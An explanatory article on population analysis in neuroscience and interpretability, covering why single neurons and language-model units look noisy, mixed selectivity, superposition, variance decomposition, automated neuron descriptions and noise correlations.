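# Why Single Units in Neural Networks Look Noisy, and How to Analyse Their Joint Activity

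## Units, populations and what "noisy" means

Population analysis is the study of a neural network, biological or artificial, through the joint activity of many of its elements. The older practice is to examine one element at a time. Neuroscientists developed most of the methods to analyse recordings from animal brains. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained AI models arrive at their outputs, now apply many of these methods to artificial networks.

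A single neuron in the cortex, or a single unit in a language model, often responds so irregularly to the variable a researcher is studying that its activity looks mostly like noise. A simple combination of many such units can still track that variable closely. Neurons vary partly at random, but a trained artificial network hardly does, so there must be another reason its units look noisy.

### Basic terms

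An artificial neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. A *unit* is one scalar component of the network's activity, and its *activation* is the number it outputs for a given input. Many papers call a unit a "neuron", but that name is better kept for the biological cell. The activations of a layer with n units form a vector a = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ). A *population* is any set of units or neurons that a researcher analyses together.

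A layer's activity vector at one moment is also a point in an n-dimensional *state space*, with one axis for each unit. Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, describe the same construction for brains. Each axis there is the firing rate of one recorded neuron, meaning the number of electrical pulses, or *spikes*, it sends per second. As activity changes, the point traces a path, or *trajectory*.

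Drawing activity this way can help researchers think of measurements that nobody would make on single cells. Ebitz and Hayden give an example from the inferotemporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. The direction of the activity vector depends on which object the animal sees, while its length predicts how well the animal will later remember the object. The length depends on every recorded neuron, including those that respond best to other objects, and a researcher studying neurons one at a time would have had little reason to combine their activity.

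A *direction* in state space is a weighted combination of units. With weights w₁ to wₙ, the corresponding *readout* is the weighted sum

y = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ,

which measures how far the state lies along that direction. Researchers compute readouts to find out what a population encodes, and networks are full of them too. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the last step of a language model, which works on text in pieces called tokens. At each token's position the model holds a vector of d numbers. To choose the next token it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and each score is a weighted sum of the same d numbers, with a different set of weights for each candidate. No unit has to stand for any particular token. In brains, likewise, Ebitz and Hayden note that neurons with no clear preference of their own can contribute to a direction that carries information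 about a task.

Whether single units deserve special attention depends partly on where they are in the network. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token's vector separately. Both add their outputs to a running vector, the *residual stream*. The MLP block also has internal units, and it applies a nonlinear function to each of them separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, call the axes defined by such units a *privileged basis*, because the architecture makes meaningful features more likely to line up with them. The MLP block's outputs have no privileged basis, so a single component of them may be no more natural to study than any other direction.

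### What happens when the same input comes twice

Neuroscientists estimate how random a neuron's firing is by showing an animal the same stimulus many times. Akella, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (*Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding*, 2025) analysed recordings from the visual cortex of 25 mice that repeatedly watched a 30-second film clip, with about 300 neurons per mouse. They computed each neuron's Fano factor, the variance of its spike count across repeats divided by its mean count. The average was 1.21, compared with 1 for a neuron that fires at random around a constant average rate (a Poisson process).

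Responses in the cat's visual cortex are similarly variable. *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex* describes a cell whose firing rates, across repeats of the same moving grating, had a standard deviation about as large as their mean. Signals arriving from below the cortex are much more consistent, so the variability does not simply come from the cortex's inputs. Some neurons are also a good deal more variable than others. In *Cortical state contributions to neuronal response variability in the early visual cortex*, two neurons recorded during repeats of a five-second film scored 0.31 and 0.87 on a ratio that compares single responses with the average response, where a higher score means more variability. The cats in that study were anaesthetised and paralysed, so their movements cannot explain the variability.

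It is hard to tell how much of this variation is random. Akella and colleagues built a model to predict each neuron's activity on single showings of the film. Features of the film alone explained 19.8% of the variance on average, and adding the animal's movements and the activity of the surrounding brain raised this to 26.7%. That left about 73% of the variance unexplained, though a better description of the film or of the animal's state might well explain part of it. *Apparent noise* is a useful name for variation that the variables under study do not explain, whether or not it is random.

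An artificial network gives a much less noisy result. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same text through a small language model twice, with no other requests alongside it, and the model's top-ranked next token was the same both times for all 32,640 predictions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that this happens because the calculation that turns input tokens into scores produces bit-for-bit identical numbers when given exactly the same set of requests.

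Randomness does enter elsewhere. Dropout randomly switches off a fraction of the units during training (*Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, 2025). Engineers normally disable it once training ends, and developers of large language models no longer use it, according to *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025). Sampling is a more familiar source of randomness. A chatbot usually picks its next token by a weighted random draw, which is why the same question can get different answers. The draw happens after the model has computed its scores, so it affects later activations only by adding a different token to the input. A researcher who feeds in a fixed text avoids it.

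Rounding is the subtlest source. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on how many requests the hardware is processing together. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured the effect on the gap between the model's two highest token scores, comparing each text run alone with the same text in a batch of 32:

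| Number format | Typical change in the gap | Top token changed (of 32,640 predictions) |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 0.084 | 320 |
| float16 (16 bits) | 0.011 | 45 |
| float32 (32 bits) | 0.000012 | 0 |

These disturbances are small. In the same model, nearly half of the gaps were larger than 1, roughly a hundred times the typical float16 change. But these changes can compound as a model generates text. Thinking Machines asked a large model the same question 1,000 times with sampling switched off and got 80 different answers, which all matched for the first 102 tokens. When the engineers kept the order of addition the same in every run, all 1,000 answers matched. Higher precision also helps. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), results that varied with the type and number of processors became nearly constant in 32-bit arithmetic.

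Repeating an input, the neuroscientist's basic test, reveals almost nothing about an artificial unit, because the unit's activation varies with the input. If that variation looks like noise, the unit is responding to something in the inputs that the researcher has not taken into account.

### Two noisy units and an exact answer

A small example shows how two units can each look noisy without any randomness. Let s be the variable a researcher is studying, for instance whether the subject of a sentence is singular (+1) or plural (−1). Let c be some other property of the sentence, such as its tone, which takes the values +2 and −2, is independent of s, and goes unmeasured. All four combinations are equally common. The two units compute

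a₁ = s + c and a₂ = s − c.

| s | c | a₁ | a₂ | a₁ + a₂ | a₁ − a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| +1 | −2 | −1 | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| −1 | +2 | 1 | −3 | −2 | 4 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | 1 | −2 | −4 |

Since s and c are independent, their variances add. The variance of s is 1 and that of c is 4, so each unit has variance 5, of which s explains 20%. The film explained about the same share in the mouse neurons. The sign of a₁ depends only on c, because c is always larger in magnitude than s, so guessing s from the sign of a₁ succeeds half the time, which is chance.

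The sum a₁ + a₂ equals 2s in every row, so a readout with equal weights gives the subject's number exactly from one sentence. The difference a₁ − a₂ equals 2c, so the pair also encodes the unmeasured variable exactly.

Someone who knew the full table could decode s from a₁ alone, because the values 3 and −1 occur only when s is +1. This works only because c takes two values. If c instead followed a normal distribution with the same variance, the best possible guess from a₁ alone would be right about 69% of the time, while the sum of the two units would still give s exactly. Recovering s exactly also requires the two units to mix the variables in different proportions. If both computed s + c, no combination of them could separate s from c.

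Neuroscientists say units like these have *mixed selectivity*, meaning their responses depend on several variables at once. Interpretability researchers call a unit *polysemantic* when it responds to things that seem unrelated. One proposed cause is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has units.

Summing the two units in this example *separates mixed variables*, and two units are enough to recover s. This differs from *averaging out random variation*. Suppose instead that a₁ and a₂ each carried s plus an independent random error of variance 4. Their average would have an error variance of 2, and the average of a hundred such units would have an error variance of 0.04. The error shrinks as units are added but never quite reaches zero. In the original example, someone could also recover s by averaging a₁ over many sentences with the same s, since the positive and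 negative values of c would cancel, but they would first have to sort the sentences by s, the variable they are trying to recover.

Joint analysis can also *use the rest of the state as context*. If we add a third unit, b = s × c, its correlation with s is zero, because a positive value means "singular" when c is positive and "plural" when c is negative. No weighting of b alone will help. But the first two units determine c, and dividing b by c gives s. A unit that looks unrelated to a variable may therefore determine it exactly once the values of the other units are known.

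Joint analysis can provide all of these benefits in a brain. An artificial network has little random variation to average away, so joint analysis helps there mostly by separating variables and supplying context.

### How two fields came to study populations

For much of the twentieth century, neuroscientists studied the brain largely through the preferences of single neurons, some of which fire for a bar at a certain angle and others for a face. The standard graph showed one neuron's average firing rate before and after some event. But in 1949 Donald Hebb argued that the basic element of computation was the cell assembly, a group of connected neurons whose reverberating activity could not be explained by studying each neuron alone. In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues introduced population vectors, which combine the preferences of many neurons into a single estimate.

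The population view spread widely only later, beginning with work on the motor cortex. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) links its popularity to new electrodes and imaging methods that record many neurons at once. Ebitz and Hayden consider the hardware less important, noting that some influential population studies did not use large simultaneous recordings and that some large recordings led to no population-level analysis. Results from single cells had also begun to look incomplete. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 study of the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode task details from the population after excluding every neuron that was selective by itself.

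In *Towards the neural population doctrine* (2019), Shreya Saxena and John Cunningham argued that the population is the essential unit of computation, drawing on work in decoding, neural dynamics, correlated variability and artificial networks. Ebitz and Hayden (2021) were sympathetic to this view but saw no need to discard the single neuron in order to study the population.

Hu and colleagues see interpretability as having followed a very similar path, from units that seemed to detect recognisable objects to codes spread over many units. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, likewise observe that both fields found they could not explain a computation from the activity of individual elements alone. The broad parallel holds, but the order of events in AI was less tidy. The idea that concepts need not correspond to single units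 dates back at least to Paul Smolensky's work in 1986. The population claim also came early in modern deep learning. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that random combinations of units in an image classifier's upper layers were as meaningful as the units themselves, and concluded that the space as a whole carried the information.

Later work found evidence against that conclusion. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) randomly rotated the axes of an image classifier's state space and found that significantly fewer of the new axes matched human concepts, which should not happen if every direction is as good as any other. Researchers nevertheless kept finding polysemantic units. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives these units as a main reason why researchers came to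 prefer directions over single units, and cites Saxena and Cunningham, among others, in support. The same paper doubts that directions are a complete description, because scaling a layer's activity up or down without changing its direction can switch later units on or off.

Both views remain in use. *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, Zada and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models and the human brain have arrived at a similar way of representing language, in which patterns of activity across many units carry sound, grammar and meaning together. Arora and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 individual MLP units could account almost completely for how a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. They looked inside the MLP block, where the axes are privileged. In their first comparison, which used an older method, they needed about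 a hundred times as many components to trace the same behaviour through the block's outputs as through its internal units.

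## Finding out why a unit looks noisy

A unit can look noisy because it varies at random, or because it responds to something the researcher hasn't accounted for. Its total variance doesn't distinguish these two causes, but a few further measurements can.

### Splitting the variance

For a unit with activation a, and a variable s that a researcher is studying, probability theory gives the identity

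Var(a) = Var(E[a|s]) + E[Var(a|s)].

Here E[a|s] is the unit's average activation over all inputs that share a value of s. The *explained variance*, Var(E[a|s]), measures how much these averages differ from one another. The *unexplained variance*, E[Var(a|s)], is the variance of the activation among inputs with the same s, averaged over the values of s. The identity holds because the difference between an activation and the overall mean is the sum of two parts: the difference between the mean for its value of s and the overall mean, and the difference between the activation and the mean for its value of s. The second part averages zero for every value of s, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add.

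The unexplained variance contains any randomness in the unit, but also the effect of every variable left out of s. Measuring one such variable, c, allows a further split:

E[Var(a|s)] = E[Var(E[a|s,c] | s)] + E[Var(a|s,c)].

The term with E[a|s,c] is the variance that c explains among inputs with the same s. The last term is the variance still unexplained, which the researcher can split further by adding variables. In an artificial network, this splitting ends when the variables identify the input completely, because only rounding error then remains. In a brain, responses vary across repeats of the same stimulus, so some variance remains even when the variables describe the stimulus completely.

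In the earlier two-unit example, s explained a variance of 1 in the unit a₁ = s + c, and the unexplained variance of 4 came entirely from the sentence's tone, c. A unit is noisy only relative to a particular variable and set of inputs. If tone took the values +1 and −1 instead of +2 and −2, s would explain 50% of the variance instead of 20%. Among sentences with the same tone, s would explain all of it.

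An explained variance of zero also doesn't show that a unit is unrelated to s. The explained variance is zero for the earlier unit b = s × c, but changing the subject's number always changes b's activation.

### Five tests

The first step is to run the same input again. In an artificial network, any change in the unit's activation beyond rounding error usually has a technical cause, such as dropout left switched on or a sampled token that changed the text. Once that is fixed, all the remaining variation comes from differences between inputs, so averaging over reruns will not reduce it. In a brain, the variance across repeats limits how much of a neuron's response any description of the stimulus can explain. If a neuron responds almost identically to every repeat but still looks noisy, its variation comes mainly from differences between stimuli, as in an artificial unit.

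The next test is to hold s fixed and vary everything else, for instance by using a hundred sentences that all have singular subjects but differ in tone, topic and length. If the activation barely changes while s is fixed, whatever the value of s, then s determines it, and the apparent noise probably came from mistakes in labelling s or from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. If the activation changes a lot, varying one property at a time will show which ones affect it.

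It also helps to do the reverse and change only s in otherwise identical sentences. A unit that adds s to other things shifts by the same amount in every context. For example, going from plural to singular always raises a₁ by 2. If the size or sign of the shift depends on the context, the variables interact, as in b, which the same change raises by 4 when c is +2 and lowers by 4 when c is −2. A unit that never shifts does not respond to s, at least in the contexts tested.

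Regression extends this to many variables at once. The researcher predicts the activation from s alone, then adds other variables, and then adds products of variables to capture interactions:

a = β₀ + β₁s + β₂c + β₃(s × c) + error.

For the two example units, the share of variance explained would be:

| Variables in the regression | a₁ = s + c | b = s × c |
|---|---|---|
| s | 20% | 0% |
| s and c | 100% | 0% |
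| s, c and s × c | 100% | 100% |

If adding a variable to the regression raises the share of variance explained, that variable accounts for part of the apparent noise. If much of an artificial unit's variance remains unexplained, the regression still lacks a variable or has the wrong form. The share should be measured on inputs that were not used to fit the regression, because adding variables never worsens the fit on the inputs that were.

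Real units become more predictable as we add variables. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared ways of describing units in image classifiers, using a separate model to estimate which concepts each image contained. In one classifier, a method that described each unit with a single concept gave predictions that had an average correlation of 0.18 with the true activations. When the same method used a weighted sum of about four concepts, the average correlation rose to 0.29.

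Neuroscientists often test for interactions with an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which checks whether the effect of one variable differs significantly across the values of another. In a simulated recurrent network of 1,000 units, *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* found a significant interaction between the choice and the phase of the task in 99.9% of the units. This count shows how common interactions are but not how large, since with enough trials the test will detect very small ones. Counts also depend on the definition of mixing. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* found that about 21.6% of the units in a trained recurrent network responded to both the stimulus and a cue giving the rule.

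A fourth test is to sample inputs from the unit's whole activation range. Researchers often look only at the inputs that activate a unit most, which can be misleading even for a very simple unit. For example, the highest value of a₁ is 3, and every sentence that produces it has a singular subject. Someone who saw only those sentences might think a₁ detects singular subjects, although across all sentences its sign does not predict whether the subject is singular or plural. A pattern that appears only among the top examples may describe little beyond the unit's extreme activations.

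Finally, the researcher should repeat the analysis on another dataset. If the relationship to s disappears, the unit may respond to something that accompanied s in the original data, or the new data may vary in ways the old data did not. If the relationship holds in several quite different datasets, s is much more likely to be part of what drives the unit.

### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

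Neuroscientists also distinguish neurons that behave like a₁ from neurons that behave like b. In *linear mixed selectivity*, a neuron's response is the sum of separate responses to each variable. In *nonlinear mixed selectivity*, the response to one variable depends on the value of another. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) studied both kinds in the prefrontal experiment that Hu and colleagues cite.

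Two monkeys each saw two different objects in succession, from a set of four, and had to remember the objects and their order. In recognition blocks, the monkey then watched another sequence and released a bar if it matched. In recall blocks, it saw three objects together and had to look at the two it remembered, in the right order. With four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks, there were 24 conditions.

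The researchers analysed 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex. One neuron responded to object C when C came first, and more strongly in the recognition task. Another responded only in the recall task when C came first, and mostly when A or D came second. This neuron would look erratic to anyone who plotted its response against the second object alone.

A linear classifier that read the whole population could identify the task and both objects with a peak accuracy close to 100%. Rigotti and colleagues then removed individual neurons' selectivity for the task. They added noise to each neuron's responses so that its average response was the same in the recognition and recall tasks, while preserving the differences between individual conditions. They kept all the neurons, although Hu and colleagues describe this step as excluding the selective ones. The classifier could still tell the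 two tasks apart on trials it had not been trained on. Its accuracy began at chance, rose as the monkey saw more objects, and improved with the number of neurons.

If every neuron has the same average activity in both tasks, so does any weighted sum of the neurons' activity. The sum therefore cannot be above a threshold in every recognition condition and below it in every recall condition, but it can be on the correct side of the threshold in most conditions. Suppose there are three conditions per task, and the sum is 1, 1 and 1 in recognition but −1, −1 and 5 in recall. Both tasks average 1, yet a threshold at zero classifies five of the six conditions correctly.

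Before the first object appears, there is only one condition per task, so at best one of the two can be classified correctly, which is chance. With two objects in memory, there are 12 conditions per task, and as many as 23 of the 24 could be classified correctly. This is possible only with nonlinear mixing, because if a neuron simply added its response to the task to its response to the objects, equalising its averages would remove all its information about the task.

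One limitation is that Rigotti and colleagues did not record all the neurons at the same time. They combined separate recordings into artificial trials, which removes any tendency of the neurons to vary together. They report that this did not appreciably change the accuracy.

#### Counting dimensions

Rigotti and colleagues also measured the *dimensionality* of the population's activity. Each of the 24 conditions gives a point in state space, and the dimensionality is the smallest number of axes needed to specify all the points. Noise makes this hard to measure directly, because random scatter spreads the points along every axis. The researchers instead counted how many ways of sorting the conditions into two groups a linear classifier could learn. If N is that number, the dimensionality is approximately

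d = log₂ N.

There are 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) ways to sort 24 conditions into two groups, so the maximum number of dimensions is 24. The researchers could not test enough neurons directly, so they added artificial neurons, made by swapping the object labels in real recordings. The measure then reached 24. Simulated neurons that each encoded a single aspect of the task gave fewer than 8 dimensions.

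High dimensionality makes a population's activity easy to use. With the full 24 dimensions, a single weighted sum and a threshold can separate any chosen set of conditions from the rest. The two-unit example shows why nonlinear mixing helps. A weighted sum of a₁ and a₂ can give either s or c. The sign of b separates the two sentences where s and c have the same sign from the two where they differ, which no weighted sum of a₁ and a₂ can do.

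The monkeys' mistakes gave some evidence that the animals rely on these extra dimensions. The recognition task produced too few errors to analyse, so the researchers compared correct and incorrect trials in the recall task, using the 121 neurons recorded during enough error trials. Dimensionality was close to its maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. The drop remained when the researchers removed the linear part of each neuron's mixed selectivity, but not when they removed the nonlinear part.

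Ebitz and Hayden point out that a classifier can fail because the responses are noisier, as well as because a dimension is missing. Some errors happen when an animal is exploring alternatives, and exploration is known to make neural activity noisier. Other studies have even found that dimensionality increases during exploration.

A general increase in noise does not fit the data well. Rigotti and colleagues concluded that changes in the variability of single neurons could not explain the drop in dimensionality. A classifier trained on correct trials also identified both objects just as accurately on error trials, so the monkeys had not simply lost track of what they had seen. Noise that mainly affects the nonlinear responses is harder to rule out. Rigotti and colleagues suggested that influences unrelated to the task might disturb those responses most. If so, part of the drop would come from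 apparent noise, caused by variables that nobody measured.

*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* found a similar pattern in mice that had to combine two cues to work out which way to turn for a reward. In the retrosplenial cortex, information about the combination was 86% lower per cell on error trials than on correct trials with the same cues. Noisier responses would also reduce this information, so the study does not settle the objection.

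*Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys comparing numbers. Some neurons responded to only one variable (a number, its place in the order or the decision), while others were mixed, responding to combinations of these.

### More features than units

Mixed selectivity can occur even when a network has as many units as variables, as in the two-unit example. In superposition, a network represents more *features* (properties of the input) than it has units. Their directions must then overlap, so reading one feature also picks up some of the others.

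The simplest case has three features, A, B and C, stored in two units. The network can give them directions 120° apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

Each active feature adds its direction to the units' activations. A feature's readout is the sum of those activations, weighted by the feature's own direction. When one feature is active alone, its readout is 1 and the readouts of the other two are −0.5, because the directions are 120° apart and the cosine of 120° is −0.5.

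| Active features | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Readout of A | Readout of B | Readout of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network sets negative readouts to zero, as many artificial units do, a single active feature is read out exactly. Two active features are each read out at half strength. Three cancel, so the readout is the same as when no features are active.

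This arrangement works well only if the features are rarely active together. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, about 3% of inputs contain at least one feature, but only 0.03% contain two or more. So 99% of the inputs with any active feature give a perfect result. If each feature were active half the time, 57% of the inputs with any active feature would contain more than one, and errors would be frequent. A network that can tolerate occasional mistakes can therefore benefit from storing many rare features in a few units.

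As a result, the individual units look noisy. If features A, B and C are independent and equally common, A explains two-thirds of unit 1's variance, and B and C explain a sixth each. A researcher studying B would conclude that five-sixths of unit 1's variance was noise. Unit 2 does not respond to A, and B and C each explain half its variance.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn arrangements like this. They trained the networks to compress artificial features and then reconstruct them. When the features were common, the networks kept only the most important ones and gave each its own dimension. When the features were rare, they stored more features than they had dimensions, sometimes arranging them in regular shapes such as a pentagon.

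Later work on language models has found directions that are easier to interpret than single units, as expected under superposition. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found this for directions learned by sparse autoencoders, even when the comparison kept only the most active units for each input. It is less clear whether these directions are the features the network uses. Hu and colleagues note that such methods do not give a unique set of features, and that retraining the same method can yield different individual features, even when the features together cover much the same part of state space.

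A unit can also be polysemantic without superposition. Both units in the two-unit example respond to two unrelated variables, although there are enough units for each variable to have its own. To show superposition, a researcher would need to find more features than units, and find that the features' directions overlap.

### How well one sentence describes a unit

If each unit mostly tracked one recognisable thing, a short description should predict its activation. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, tested this by using GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP units in the language model GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain the procedure. Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 pieces of text through GPT-2 XL and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated a given unit most. GPT-4 wrote a short description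 of what these texts had in common. A second copy of GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the unit's activation on each token of other text. Each description's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

The average score was only about 0.15. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that a straight-line prediction explains, which here is about 2%. In its summary of the work, OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. More than 1,000 units scored at least 0.8, but most were not very interesting. Scores were generally lower in later layers. GPT-4's limitations explain only part of the poor results, since descriptions written by people also had low scores, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024).

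Even the highest-scoring descriptions were unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested a random sample of 300 units whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. For each unit, the researchers collected sentences containing words that fitted the description, and others containing words on which the unit was active. On average, the unit was active on 64% of the words that fitted its description (the *precision*), and the description covered 50% of the words on which the unit was active (the *recall*). These results were almost unrelated to the original scores (a correlation of 0.1).

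The original scoring method explains much of the discrepancy. It used ten pieces of text per unit, five that activated the unit strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a unit responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but a random piece of text will hardly ever contain "2001", so the mistake is unlikely to affect the score.

In the same study, the researchers trained linear probes to detect each description's concept from groups of 16 units with similar descriptions. These probes scored 0.73 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. Probes trained on 16 randomly chosen units from the same layer scored 0.69, so information about the concept must have been spread widely through the layer, and choosing units by their descriptions added little. The researchers also found little or no evidence that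 changing the described units changed the model's behaviour in the way the descriptions implied.

More recent descriptions score much higher, at least on the same kind of test. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, described all 458,752 MLP units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They generated 25 candidate descriptions for each unit and kept the best. On 100 randomly chosen units, their descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. Part of the improvement came from a model they had trained to predict the activations. When an ordinary prompted model made the predictions instead, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34 respectively. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, reached averages of 0.39 to 0.66 in different layers of three language models, but only after splitting each unit into several meanings.

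The choice of test examples makes a large difference. Choi and colleagues mostly used the text that activated each unit most, and they note that their descriptions may not fit its weaker activations. Oikarinen and colleagues tried to measure the correlation over all inputs, for 100 units in each of two image classifiers. Asking people to check every image would have cost about $600 per description, so they mostly selected images on which the unit was very active and the described concept was likely to be present, then corrected for this selection in the calculation.

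| Study | Units | Test examples | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | All 307,200 in GPT-2 XL | 5 top, 5 random | 0.15 |
| Choi and colleagues | 100 random units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20 top, 5 random | 0.61, or 0.38 with a prompted model |
| Liu and colleagues | 200 most often active units per layer | Separate examples for each meaning | 0.39 to 0.66 |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | 200 random units in two image classifiers | Estimated over all images | 0.12 to 0.19 |

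These figures can't be ranked against each other because the models, units and methods all differ. Oikarinen and colleagues also found that their paid raters mislabelled about 13% of images, which would have lowered the correlations. Even so, the best of the five methods they tested with raters was the only one designed to fit the whole activation range. Two newer methods built on large language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers thought this was partly because the newer methods focused on top examples.

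Some researchers now describe the whole population's state in words, rather than one unit at a time. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) discusses a method in which one language model turns an activation vector into text and another tries to reconstruct the vector from that text. The descriptions are readable and informative, but they sometimes contain false statements about the input, and further training does not make these errors less frequent.

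### Different meanings in different datasets

A description of a unit can also fit one dataset and fail on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied unit 221 in the final layer of BERT, an early transformer language model. The questions from the website Quora that activated the unit most asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date. The top sentences from a collection of novels described people taking out objects, such as a business card from a pocket. Each set of sentences suggested a clear meaning for the unit, but the three meanings were unrelated.

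The researchers then tested whether this was common. They collected about 625,000 sentences from four datasets and recorded the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer computes for each sentence as a whole. They chose some of these units at random, along with some random directions through the same state space. For each unit or direction, two people looked at the ten sentences from a dataset that activated it most and noted any pattern. They also looked at sets of ten random sentences, without knowing which sets were random.

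| What determined the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A single unit | 25 | 80% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random choice | 29 | 14% |

On average, each unit showed 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Random directions looked as meaningful as units, but the units came from a layer's output. The result may not hold inside an MLP block, where the basis is privileged.

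Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to several causes. Each dataset covers only a small part of what people write, and the four datasets occupied such different regions of state space that a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The top sentences in a given direction therefore come from a different region in each dataset. Within a region, sentences on similar topics tend to lie close together, so the few furthest along a direction often share a topic even if the direction is unrelated to it. In the Quora data, the most unusual 1% of sentences made up 48% of the top examples, though the illusion persisted after the researchers removed them. Some of the people looking for patterns also found them much more readily than others.

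Some directions kept a consistent meaning. For each unit, the researchers sorted the sentences in a dataset into five equal groups by activation, then checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. A steady change would happen by chance 1.7% of the time, but in a single dataset it happened for 23% to 30% of the combinations of unit and word. Only 1.9% of combinations showed a steady change in all four datasets, though chance would almost never produce that. Most of the words were very common, such as "can", "is" and "was".

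## Averaging across units and repeats

Averaging reduces variation between measurements and keeps what they have in common. A researcher can average over repeats of a stimulus, over neurons or units, or over time. How well this works depends on whether the unwanted variation is independent between measurements and how much of the signal is also lost.

### How much precision averaging adds

Suppose the activity of each of N neurons is a variable s plus a random error with variance σ². If the errors are independent, the mean activity of the N neurons has an error variance of σ²/N. In practice, though, the errors tend to vary together across repeats of the same stimulus, which neuroscientists call *noise correlation*.

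Let every pair of errors have the same correlation ρ, and therefore a covariance of ρσ². The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. There are N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both orders, so the sum of the errors has variance Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N²:

Var(mean) = σ²[1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ].

With N = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the variance of the average is σ²(0.01 + 0.099) = 0.109σ², about the same as for nine independent neurons (0.111σ²). Adding more neurons hardly reduces the variance, because it can never fall below ρσ² = 0.1σ², which is what ten independent neurons would give.

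| Correlation ρ | 10 neurons are worth | 100 neurons are worth | 1,000 neurons are worth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.06 | 6.5 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |

These correlations are realistic. *Noise correlations in neural ensemble activity* (Hazon, Minces and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual range as 0.01 to 0.2. *Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding* (Rumyantsev, Lecoq and colleagues, 2020) reports a measured average of 0.06 in the mouse visual cortex. *Variability of Neuronal Responses* describes an influential proposal that the brain reduces noise by pooling groups of about 100 neurons with similar responses. At a correlation of 0.06, a group of that size already provides most of the precision that any number of such neurons could.

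Averaging over repeats doesn't have this limit. If the errors on different trials are independent, averaging R trials divides the whole variance by R, including the part that the neurons share. Averaging ten trials of a single neuron gives a variance of 0.1σ², slightly lower than that from one trial of 100 neurons at ρ = 0.1. But an animal often has to act on a single presentation, so it can't average over repeats as a researcher can. Slow changes, such as the animal becoming drowsy, can also make errors on nearby trials correlated.

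### When shared noise cancels

The formula above assumes that every neuron responds to s in the same way. Suppose instead that half of them have activity −s plus an error, while ρ is still 0.1 for every pair. We can then estimate s by subtracting the summed activity of this half from that of the other half and dividing by N. The result is still s plus an error, but anything that raises every neuron's activity by the same amount now cancels. The error variance is σ²(1 − ρ)/N, or 0.009σ² for 100 neurons, which is about a twelfth of the earlier figure and slightly lower than if the neurons were independent.

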